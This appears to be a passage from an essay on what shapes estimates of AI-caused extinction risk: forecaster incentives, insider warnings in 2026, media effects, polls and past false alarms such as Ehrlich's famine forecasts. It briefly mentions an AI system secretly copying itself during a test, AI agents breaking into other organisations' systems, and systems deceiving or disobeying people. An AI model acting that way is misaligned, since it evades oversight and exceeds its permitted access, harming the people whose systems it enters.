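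Both surveys covered hazards that scientists can at least partly measure. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values and worldviews influence their opinions about risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, values and worldviews should influence judgements about human extinction more than judgements about a chemical's effects on rats.

### Forecasts that somebody checked

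Stock analysts forecast companies' profits, so we can compare their forecasts with the actual profits. They work for brokerages, which earn commissions when people trade shares and fees when companies issue them, and optimism tends to increase both.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000, and treated a move to a more prestigious brokerage as a promotion. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those who mostly forecast profits above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less for an analyst's career when the brokerage had handled a share issue for the company the analyst covered, and during the stock boom of the late 1990s.

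This system can produce biased forecasts even if every forecaster is honest. If brokerages promote optimists, the best-known analysts will be optimists. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004) found evidence that analysts' optimism had several causes, including financial incentives, errors of reasoning and choosing to follow companies with better prospects.

How soon a forecast can be checked also seems to matter. Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, measured how much of each brokerage's revenue came from trading commissions and from investment banking. In more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly profits, neither share had any detectable relation to accuracy or bias. In 38,000 forecasts of long-term growth, however, analysts were more optimistic if their employer depended more on commissions. Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts protect their reputations when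 investors will soon see their mistakes, an early check that people forecasting human extinction by 2100 do not face.

Economists have a different incentive, because they can attract clients by standing out. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model forecasters who all have the same information and whose employers value both accuracy and publicity. The publicity goes to whoever predicts the outcome correctly, and forecasters who make the same correct prediction share it. Someone who predicts the value x can expect to earn:

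expected pay = w − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x) / n(x)

Here w is a fixed amount, μ is the average of the possible outcomes, and s is the penalty for inaccuracy. P is the value of the publicity, b is how much of it the employer passes on, f(x) is the probability of x, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict it.

If forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy (b = 0), they all predict μ. If they are rewarded only for publicity (s = 0), their predictions spread out in proportion to the probability of each outcome. Suppose 50 economists in this second situation agree that there is a 10% chance of a recession. If none of them predicts one, any economist who switches would get all the publicity if a recession came. Economists keep switching until five of the 50 predict a recession. Newspaper readers then see economists who appear to disagree, although all 50 still believe the chance is 10%.

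Laster and colleagues compared this prediction with 20 years of forecasts of American economic growth. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster. Mitchell and Pearce report similar results for interest rates and exchange rates, with independent economists making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

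Publicity pushes estimates away from the average in both directions. This effect could be stronger for AI than for economics, because economists get publicity for their forecasts only if they turn out to be right, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99%, or at zero, gets attention that day and will probably never face consequences for being wrong. The estimates that journalists quote most are likely to be more extreme than those of the typical informed person.

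People can also be biased without any money or publicity at stake. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000), 343 doctors estimated how long 468 patients would live when referring them to hospice care in Chicago. Only 20% of the predictions were accurate. The median patient lived 24 days, while the doctors' median estimate was 77 days (*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*). On average, the doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times longer than they did (UChicago Medicine, *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients*, 2000).

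The most experienced quarter of the doctors did best, but accuracy fell the longer a doctor had known the patient. Perhaps knowing a patient well makes it harder to expect the worst, and people who have spent years building an AI system may feel some of the same reluctance. The comparison is loose, and doctors aren't always too hopeful: the review lists thirteen overestimates of median survival and five underestimates, one of them by 86 days. The errors also show that people can be badly biased about events only weeks away, so a short horizon may help only if someone checks the forecasts against what happened.

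### Incentives in both directions

People at AI companies have financial reasons to understate the danger. Many own shares, which could lose value if public alarm led to strict regulation or drove customers away. With stock offerings approaching, the amounts at stake are very large. A senior employee may also worry that warning of high risk would mean losing colleagues' trust or being left out of decisions.

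Staff at safety organisations have reasons to make the risk sound large, because donors pay for their work only if they believe the risk is serious. A researcher who concluded that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million might need a new career and would disappoint some friends. Even lowering an estimate from 20% to 2% might lose someone a grant. The usual reply is that people with these skills could earn far more elsewhere. That is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers are in it for the pay, but it doesn't address the risk of losing funding once they are in the field.

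AI companies can also have incentives to overstate risk, and safety organisations to understate it. A company may want investors to believe that its technology will be immensely powerful, and a large company might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A safety organisation that wants to influence officials may give a moderate estimate to avoid sounding eccentric.

There are so many incentives that a critic can find one to explain any estimate. The case about stock analysts is more convincing because Hong and Kubik measured what happened to the analysts' careers. Someone could do the same for AI by collecting researchers' published estimates and checking whether those who gave higher ones later got more grants or better jobs than equally qualified colleagues. They could also check whether outspoken company staff miss out on promotions. Until then, we can identify the likely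 direction of some incentives but not how much they change anyone's estimate.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Conitzer thinks scepticism about companies' claims is healthy, especially since some companies are likely to go public soon at extremely high valuations. But Conitzer doubts that any company would base its marketing on how much damage its product could do.

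A warning that AI might kill everyone won't attract a bank choosing software, but it might attract an investor, who could conclude that a technology capable of ending humanity could also do most human work. It is therefore reasonable to suspect marketing when a company says that its systems will soon be extraordinarily capable. Marketing is a less plausible motive when employees say that their company doesn't know how to control such systems, because that would be an odd thing to tell investors.

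If the alarm is marketing, people at AI companies should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon described the opposite in his resignation thread of September 2026. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, while he hears the same people express fear.

At least one official publication fits Coxon's description. Conitzer points out that Anthropic, in its post on AI systems that build better AI systems, expects a fairly undramatic outcome in which elections, drug trials and other slow processes still set the pace of life for most people. Although Anthropic also encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology, a company trying to sell through fear could have written something much more frightening.

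Even if the warnings are sincere, they may be wrong. Conitzer's impression is that many of the employees who speak out mean what they say, but he does not base any argument on it. He says that several hacking incidents have put the danger AI poses to cybersecurity beyond doubt, but that there is less direct evidence about what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves.

### Do the professions disagree?

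If employers had a strong effect on what people say about AI, forecasts should differ between professions. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in the first three waves of its expert panel, LEAP, in 2025. It compared the forecasts of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress.

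Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the institute's threshold. The excess may not be meaningful, because the same people answered many of the questions, which tends to make false differences occur in clusters. The institute's conclusion that the professions do not differ systematically seems fair.

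Economists as a group were not much more sceptical about AI progress than computer scientists, and industry staff were not much more excited than everyone else. This makes two popular stories about these groups less likely. If an incentive had shifted a whole profession's forecasts of the next few years by a large amount, the shift should have been visible.

Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size. Only 20 of the industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the panel provides little evidence about the people with the most at stake. The comparison also can't detect a bias that all four professions share.

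The questions were also mostly about progress and adoption, such as how much electricity AI will use or how many work hours it will assist, and many had answers due in 2030. Such near-term questions may not reveal bias, since the effects of stock analysts' conflicts of interest appeared only in long-term forecasts. The panel's superforecasters also mostly agreed with its experts about progress, yet in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts differed eightfold in their odds of extinction. Two groups can therefore expect similar progress and still disagree greatly about the risk it brings. The AI Impacts survey included questions about extinction and found no gap between industry and academia, but it too provides little evidence about staff at the leading companies.

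Company heads are a clearer exception. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Other chief executives made much bolder predictions than the panel too. They have more reason than their employees to impress investors, but they also see their companies' plans and unreleased systems. And people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to found an AI company. We can't tell from the gap alone which of these explains their predictions.

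### What insiders said in 2026

If Coxon is right, reporting bias makes AI companies' public statements understate how worried their senior staff are. Two sets of statements from 2026 provide some evidence on whether he is right.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a "real risk" that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

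So concern about losing control extends beyond safety teams and outsiders. But the statement gives no probability, doesn't mention extinction, and calls for the means to slow down but not for a slowdown. Signing carried little risk, at least for employees whose chief executive had already signed, and rules that bind every company would not put any one company at a disadvantage. We also don't know how many people declined to sign.

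The common text calls for an "option to buy time", but in the comments beneath it, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. That would be unnecessary if everyone in the industry already knew what the others thought. The statement's mild wording shows that a joint text can make some of its signatories sound calmer than they are. It doesn't prove that anyone was hiding their fears, because a text with more than a thousand signatures has to be acceptable to its most cautious supporters.

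In September, the individual statements were much blunter. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His work was to make AI more capable, so his job did not depend on fear of it. He posted about what insiders believe, and less than an hour and a half later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

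Others at the companies agreed. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said such fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried but did not know what probability to put on extinction. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was not marketing. Zeteo asked whether employees would still feel that way when the planned stock offering brought in billions. The question is fair, because people who offer to give up money don't lose any until someone accepts.

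Digital Market Reports reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson's complaint is evidence about how the company behaves, and only indirectly about the chance of a catastrophe.

These statements support Coxon's account, because people who had been quieter in public turned out to be very worried once a colleague had spoken. Managers have played down technical dangers before, as NASA's did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But Zeteo set out to collect warnings, so its list of nine people doesn't show how many of their colleagues are calm. Someone who thought the risk was 0.1% had little reason to post that week, and might have feared the reaction. Coxon was also describing how executives phrase things,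 so we can't work out from his remark whether an executive who says 10% privately believes 12% or 50%.

An anonymous poll at each leading company would be a much better measure, and could also show whether some staff exaggerate their fears because alarm has become normal among their colleagues.

### When a warning goes against the speaker's interests

People tend to believe a tobacco scientist who says that smoking is harmful more readily than one who says it is safe. Bayes' rule shows when this is reasonable. Suppose we are unsure whether the risk from AI is high or low. After hearing a warning, we should update as follows:

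new odds that the risk is high = old odds × (chance of a warning if the risk is high / chance of a warning if it is low)

Company insiders can damage their careers or reputations by speaking out. If they would warn the public 10% of the time when the risk is high and 2% of the time when it is low, a warning from one of them multiplies the odds of high risk by 5. Paid advocates have a job that involves warning people. If they would do so 90% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low, a warning from one of them multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though they are much more likely than insiders to speak up when the risk is high.

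To see the effect on an estimate, let "high" mean a 20% chance of catastrophe and "low" a 1% chance, and suppose we start out thinking the two equally likely. Our estimate is then 10.5%, and it changes as follows:

| Speaker | Statement | Odds that the risk is high | New estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company insider | Warns | Multiplied by 5 | 16.8% |
| Company insider | Stays silent | Multiplied by 0.92 | 10.1% |
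| Paid advocate | Warns | Multiplied by 1.5 | 12.4% |
| Paid advocate | Does not warn | Multiplied by 0.25 | 4.8% |

One insider's silence is almost no evidence about the risk, because insiders usually stay silent whether the danger is large or small. But if someone paid to warn about AI risk doesn't warn, that is strong evidence of safety. A safety researcher who risks a grant by publicly concluding that the danger is small deserves at least as much attention as an employee who resigns in alarm.

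Silence from many insiders can together be substantial evidence of lower risk. If 1,000 insiders decided independently whether to speak, we would expect about 100 warnings in the high-risk case and 20 in the low-risk case. About 50 warnings would barely change the odds. Fifty alarmed employees would look overwhelming in the news, so readers need to know how many others could have spoken and didn't.

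The 2026 insiders differ from those in this example, mostly in ways that weaken the evidence. Their warnings were not independent. Hubinger, Wang and Thomas spoke after Coxon had started a public argument that soon reached television. They probably gave up less by speaking than he had, and they may all have been relying on the same conversations and test results. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each of them would count some of the evidence several times.

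Second, people who resign in protest are not typical employees. Some AI companies attract people who were already worried about AI, and they may speak out whether or not they see anything alarming at work. If 10% of insiders would warn when the risk is high and 6% when it is low, a warning multiplies the odds that the risk is high by only about 1.7. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and supported Coxon's account, wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been his day job. His statement is good evidence that such fears exist inside the company, but weaker evidence that something there changed his mind.

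Third, dissent can bring rewards. A researcher who resigns with a public warning may lose future earnings but gain a large audience, the admiration of people who share the concern and perhaps a job at a safety organisation. Coxon was on CNN within days. This doesn't suggest that he spoke out for fame, and few people can predict which post will attract millions of readers. But if warnings become a reliable route to recognition, more people will issue them when the risk is low, and each warning will be weaker evidence that the risk is high.

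It can also be unclear whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's 25% estimate might frighten customers and regulators, or it might persuade them that his company is the responsible one. When we can't tell which effect is larger, we have no good reason to multiply the odds by 5 for an executive's warning, and the same goes for an executive's reassurance.

Support from people outside the companies is also inconclusive. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Outsiders don't need to sell an AI company's products, so their agreement is further evidence against the theory that these warnings are marketing. But Christiano has worked on these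 dangers for years, so a new warning from him is less surprising than one from a long-standing sceptic would be.

Inside access also helps less with judging extinction risk than with judging the next generation of systems. If insiders base their extinction estimates mostly on public arguments, they would warn about as often whether the risk was high or low, so even a brave warning should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk.

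## How news and online media affect estimates

Most people who heard about the insiders' warnings in September 2026 did so through news sites, television or social media. People can learn from such coverage about a danger they had overlooked, but frequent mentions can also make an unlikely event feel likely.

Psychologists usually explain the second effect by availability, which means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who defined the term in *Availability*, noted that this generally works because common things are usually easier to remember. It goes wrong when something else makes the examples memorable, such as a vivid film or a week of headlines.

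### Causes of death in the newspaper

In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and by how much. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

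The local newspaper's coverage was similarly distorted. Over 184 days, it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues warned participants about these biases and asked them to correct for them, but the participants couldn't.

Combs and Slovic followed this up in 1979 with a study of two newspapers on opposite coasts, summarised in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates of deaths from each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. Among causes with the same true frequency, the correlation was higher, at 0.89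 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warned that the influence could go in either direction, because editors may print what readers already care about.

These studies became standard evidence that the media distort people's sense of risk, but only their finding about media coverage has held up. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that also measured both media coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, the media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* (Gardiner and Allan) describes the same pattern in recent American news, where homicide and terrorism get more coverage than chronic disease. But only the original American participants overestimated dramatic deaths more than undramatic ones. Across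 the three studies, the data were about seven times as probable if there was no such difference as if there was one.

Deaths among people's friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur concludes that people consider where their examples come from, and may discount the ones they know only from the news.

This is reassuring about homicide and diabetes, but it may not apply to AI catastrophe. Nobody has lost a relative to one, so people can't check media coverage against their own experience. They have to rely on news, fiction, arguments and the opinions of people they know.

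Availability could also make estimates of AI catastrophe too low. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains struggled to imagine floods larger than any they had experienced, and so prepared for nothing worse. Someone who judges AI by the accidents they remember might likewise dismiss extinction. Slovic and colleagues also give an example of the opposite effect. In the 1970s, scientists publicly raised some remote dangers of genetic engineering and soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity.

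### Information and repetition

Reading about AI risk should change an estimate only when it supplies new evidence. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 5%, then reads that an AI system secretly copied itself during a test. If this news reasonably doubles the odds, her estimate should rise to 9.5%. Nine more articles about the same test give her no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 9.5%. But if each one makes her a little more uneasy and raises her odds by another 10%, she will end up at 20%.

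Readers can't always tell that a message is a repeat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups had begun paying popular online creators to carry their warnings. One organisation's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI, which may be the same organisation, sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

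A sponsored video can be accurate and informative, but someone who hears the same warning from three creators may not realise that one organisation paid for all three. The same would be true if an AI company paid for reassuring videos.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured the effects of headlines about AI in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read no headlines.

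Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the effect could have been due to chance. We also can't convert a rise of 0.28 points into a change in anyone's p(doom), because the question combined two ideas by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm.

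Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to test a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. Even people who had just read about extinction considered present harms, such as bias and misinformation, more likely than extinction.

The experiments took place between February and June 2024, when fewer people had heard that AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. Another headline might have less effect on someone who followed the news in September 2026.

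Advocates have tested messages too, but mostly to learn what moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and measured their concern rather than their estimates of risk. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting support.

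Reading longer texts can change opinions about AI within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to existential catastrophe, did not clearly change. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed either, so the reading did not make every outcome of AI seem more likely to them.

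The change in views on social impact is the more reliable of the two results, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so the later set may have prompted more pessimistic answers. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. Another 718 participants read neutral articles. Half of the versions described AI in human terms and half avoided such language, but this made little difference. This suggests that an article's content matters more than whether it uses words like "thinks" to describe AI.

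In a few studies, participants give a probability. *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a brief summary from PulseAugur, reports that people's estimates rose by an average of only 1.3% after they read arguments for the risk, and that estimates fell more often than they rose when counterarguments were included.

### An evening at Harvard

The change was larger at Nate Soares's Harvard talk, where the average estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was already unusual before the talk, since published AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The event promoted the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who found that title absurd probably didn't attend.

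The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the answers show the same selection. Kestin and Soares report that 93% of the 89 respondents agreed before the talk began. When other pollsters used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points between the audience and the undergraduates.

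The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption excludes futures in which governments step in, so a person could answer 60% and still have a much lower p(doom).

The averages look more precise than the answers were, because attendees chose among seven ranges and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%. The median also jumped from 50% to 70%, although the share of attendees giving at least 40% rose only from 57% to 65%.

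Without a control group, even a precisely measured change would be hard to attribute to the arguments. People sometimes answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question for longer. Some may have wanted to please a speaker who was still in the room, though the survey was anonymous. Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 did not answer afterwards. If people who found the talk unconvincing were less likely to fill in the second survey, the average rise among the remaining 89 would overstate its effect. If those 40 did not change their minds, the average rise for all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

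The organisers could have addressed some of these problems by randomly splitting the audience in half. One half would have answered both surveys before the talk, with an hour on another subject in between, and the other half would have answered one survey before the talk and one after. If both halves had moved by six points, the talk would have had no effect. The difference between newcomers, who mostly raised their estimates, and self-described experts, who did not, is harder to explain by repeated questioning alone. But attendees reported how much they knew only after the event, when the talk might have changed how expert they felt.

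### The coverage of September 2026

A sudden wave of news can serve as a natural experiment because it exposes people to a message without a researcher arranging it. If pollsters ask the same question shortly before and after the news, a jump in the answers suggests that it had an effect. The public argument that began with Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 looks like a good opportunity for such a test.

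*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, one from January and four from the weeks around the surge.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
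| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
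| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

The first and last polls are the most alike, but Fox News asked about the use of AI and The Economist about its advance. Many people who are comfortable with how others use chatbots may still dislike how fast the technology is improving. The share of worried voters was 12 points higher in the last poll, which is more than sampling error would explain, but the different wording may account for some of the gap.

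In September, CBS News and Quinnipiac asked about slowing down AI only about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. Some people may have changed their minds during that week, but the more likely cause is that Quinnipiac offered a pause "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds more reasonable than a pause with no stated purpose. If wording can produce a gap of this size, the 12-point difference between January and October could be entirely due to wording. To test whether opinion changed, one pollster would need to repeat the same question, and none of these five polls repeats a question from another.

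In January, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly. In October, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told The Economist the same. Something besides the poll's wording probably changed, because new wording would normally affect both parties by similar amounts, but the gap between them more than doubled. By October, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats were attacking the administration over AI before the midterm elections. Some voters may therefore have been following their party rather than the arguments about AI.

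Even identical questions could not have isolated the effect of the extinction warnings, because other events could also have changed opinion. In the preceding months, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Axios points out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

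The polls in the table also measure what people want rather than what they expect. People who want to slow AI down might fear extinction, unemployment or a higher electricity bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to measuring expectations, reporting that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But harm can mean anything from a false police report to the end of humanity, and people can worry about something without thinking it probable.

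### What the experts read

Nearly all this evidence is about the public, but the estimates that most need explaining come from AI researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders. Many of them knew the arguments that AI could cause extinction years before the public did. If people react most strongly the first time they hear an argument, as the Harvard newcomers seemed to, one more article would affect an expert less than it affected the people in the experiments. But experts may read about AI every day for years, and no experiment has tested the effect of that.

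The closest evidence is Field's experiment, in which short texts did not clearly change AI experts' views. Experts may be hard to sway because they look for flaws in what they read. In written comments, one respondent dismissed the text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to drawing conclusions by extending a line on a graph. Experts might be less critical, however, of writers they have chosen to follow.

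Someone who follows mainly AI safety researchers will see many examples of systems deceiving or disobeying people, but few of systems doing as they were told. Someone who follows mainly engineers may see new products, failed predictions and jokes about people who expect doom. Both could get a misleading picture even if every post they read were accurate, because each misses the posts the other sees.

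An old experiment suggests that expertise offers little protection against such gaps. Slovic and colleagues describe how students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures due to each. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% to "all other problems". For a second group, the researchers removed three branches, including the ignition, so "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only about doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

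An AI expert whose feed describes ten ways to lose control of AI, but seldom the ways people might notice and intervene, may similarly underrate the chance of intervention and so give a higher estimate of catastrophe. A feed that covers only today's faults may instead lower an expert's estimate by leading them to underrate dangers that require more capable systems.

Alarming coverage can give an expert good reason to lower an estimate if it suggests that society will respond. Growing public attention lowered the estimates of three concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The coverage of September 2026 could have lowered some safety researchers' estimates in the same way, while frightening other people.

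To find out which effects dominate, researchers would need a record of what experts read, preferably from their devices, because people remember their reading poorly. They would also need to ask each expert privately for a probability estimate before and after the reading, with identical wording, and note which articles contained information new to the expert. Worried people choose worrying feeds, so comparing the readers of different feeds would not be enough. Researchers could instead pay volunteers to follow a randomly chosen set of accounts for two months, then ask for their estimates again a few months after the payments stopped.

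Such a study would have to be fairly large. The average rise at Harvard was about 0.26 in log-odds. If the changes in experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. With groups of 22, about as many as read each of Field's texts, they could reliably detect only a change at least as large as one from 5% to 11%. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts from the same panel of experts in repeated waves, so adding questions about their reading would be an easy way to start.

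## Past technologies: false alarms and missed warnings

We can't yet check estimates of AI catastrophe against the outcome, but we can check many older warnings about technology to see who was right and what position they held. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have occurred even without preventive action. A missed warning is a serious harm that the responsible experts or institutions had dismissed or played down. When a predicted harm does not occur, we also have to ask whether prevention explains it, because a warning that worked can look like a false alarm.

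### The famines of the 1970s

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb*, which declared the battle to feed humanity lost and said that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. According to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026), the book grew out of the last week of a ten-week course on human evolution. Students talked about the lectures, invitations followed, and the head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, urged Ehrlich to write a book. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich and his wife Anne finished a draft in about three weeks, and that it became a best-seller only after he appeared on the *Tonight Show* in 1970.

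Famines struck South Asia, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. The economist Stephen Devereux counted four to five million deaths from starvation, most of them due to war. Ehrlich had forecast "hundreds of millions" of deaths. If that means at least 200 million, his forecast was at least 40 times too high. *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* criticizes some obituaries for ignoring the hundreds of millions of people affected by famine in recent decades, but Ehrlich's forecast was about deaths. Our World in Data finds that the death rate from famine fell to very low levels in the second half of the twentieth century.

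Ehrlich told OpenMind that slower population growth, along with advances in farming, had helped to avert the crisis. Annual growth fell from 2.09% in 1968 to 1.05% in 2020, but most of the people who needed food in the 1970s were already alive in 1968, so slower growth can't explain much about that decade. New seeds and fertilisers explain more, and plant breeders were working on the seeds long before his book came out. Ehrlich had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, so he can't consistently credit prevention for the fact that no such rise happened.

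He also defended himself by saying he had offered scenarios, not predictions. The book does contain that caution, but in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come sometime in the next 15 years.

A physicist had already made a more precise forecast of the same kind. As DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls, the predicted doomsday fell on a Friday the 13th. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had fitted past world population to a formula:

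N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. The formula gives 2.8 billion for 1960, when the true figure was about 3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when it was 7.8 billion. A formula that fits centuries of data can still fail within a lifetime if the process that produced the data changes.

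Ehrlich was an expert on insects, not agriculture. He reasoned from ecology, where a species' population crashes once it exhausts its resources, and he underestimated how people would respond to scarcity. The error seems to have done little damage to his reputation among fellow scientists. In 1990 he won both a MacArthur Fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, though his work on evolution was enough to justify either award. After he died in March 2026, a leading scientific journal published a tribute calling him a "visionary". Demsas (2026) objected angrily in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

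The alarm over population growth harmed other people more than it harmed Ehrlich. International organisations were already promoting birth control in poor countries, and Ehrlich's book added to the alarm behind their programmes. According to Smithsonian magazine, India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone, and many of its states required sterilisation for access to water, ration cards or medical care. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns, although he did not call for their brutality. Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, also links Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth to oppressive policies.

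### The bet on metals

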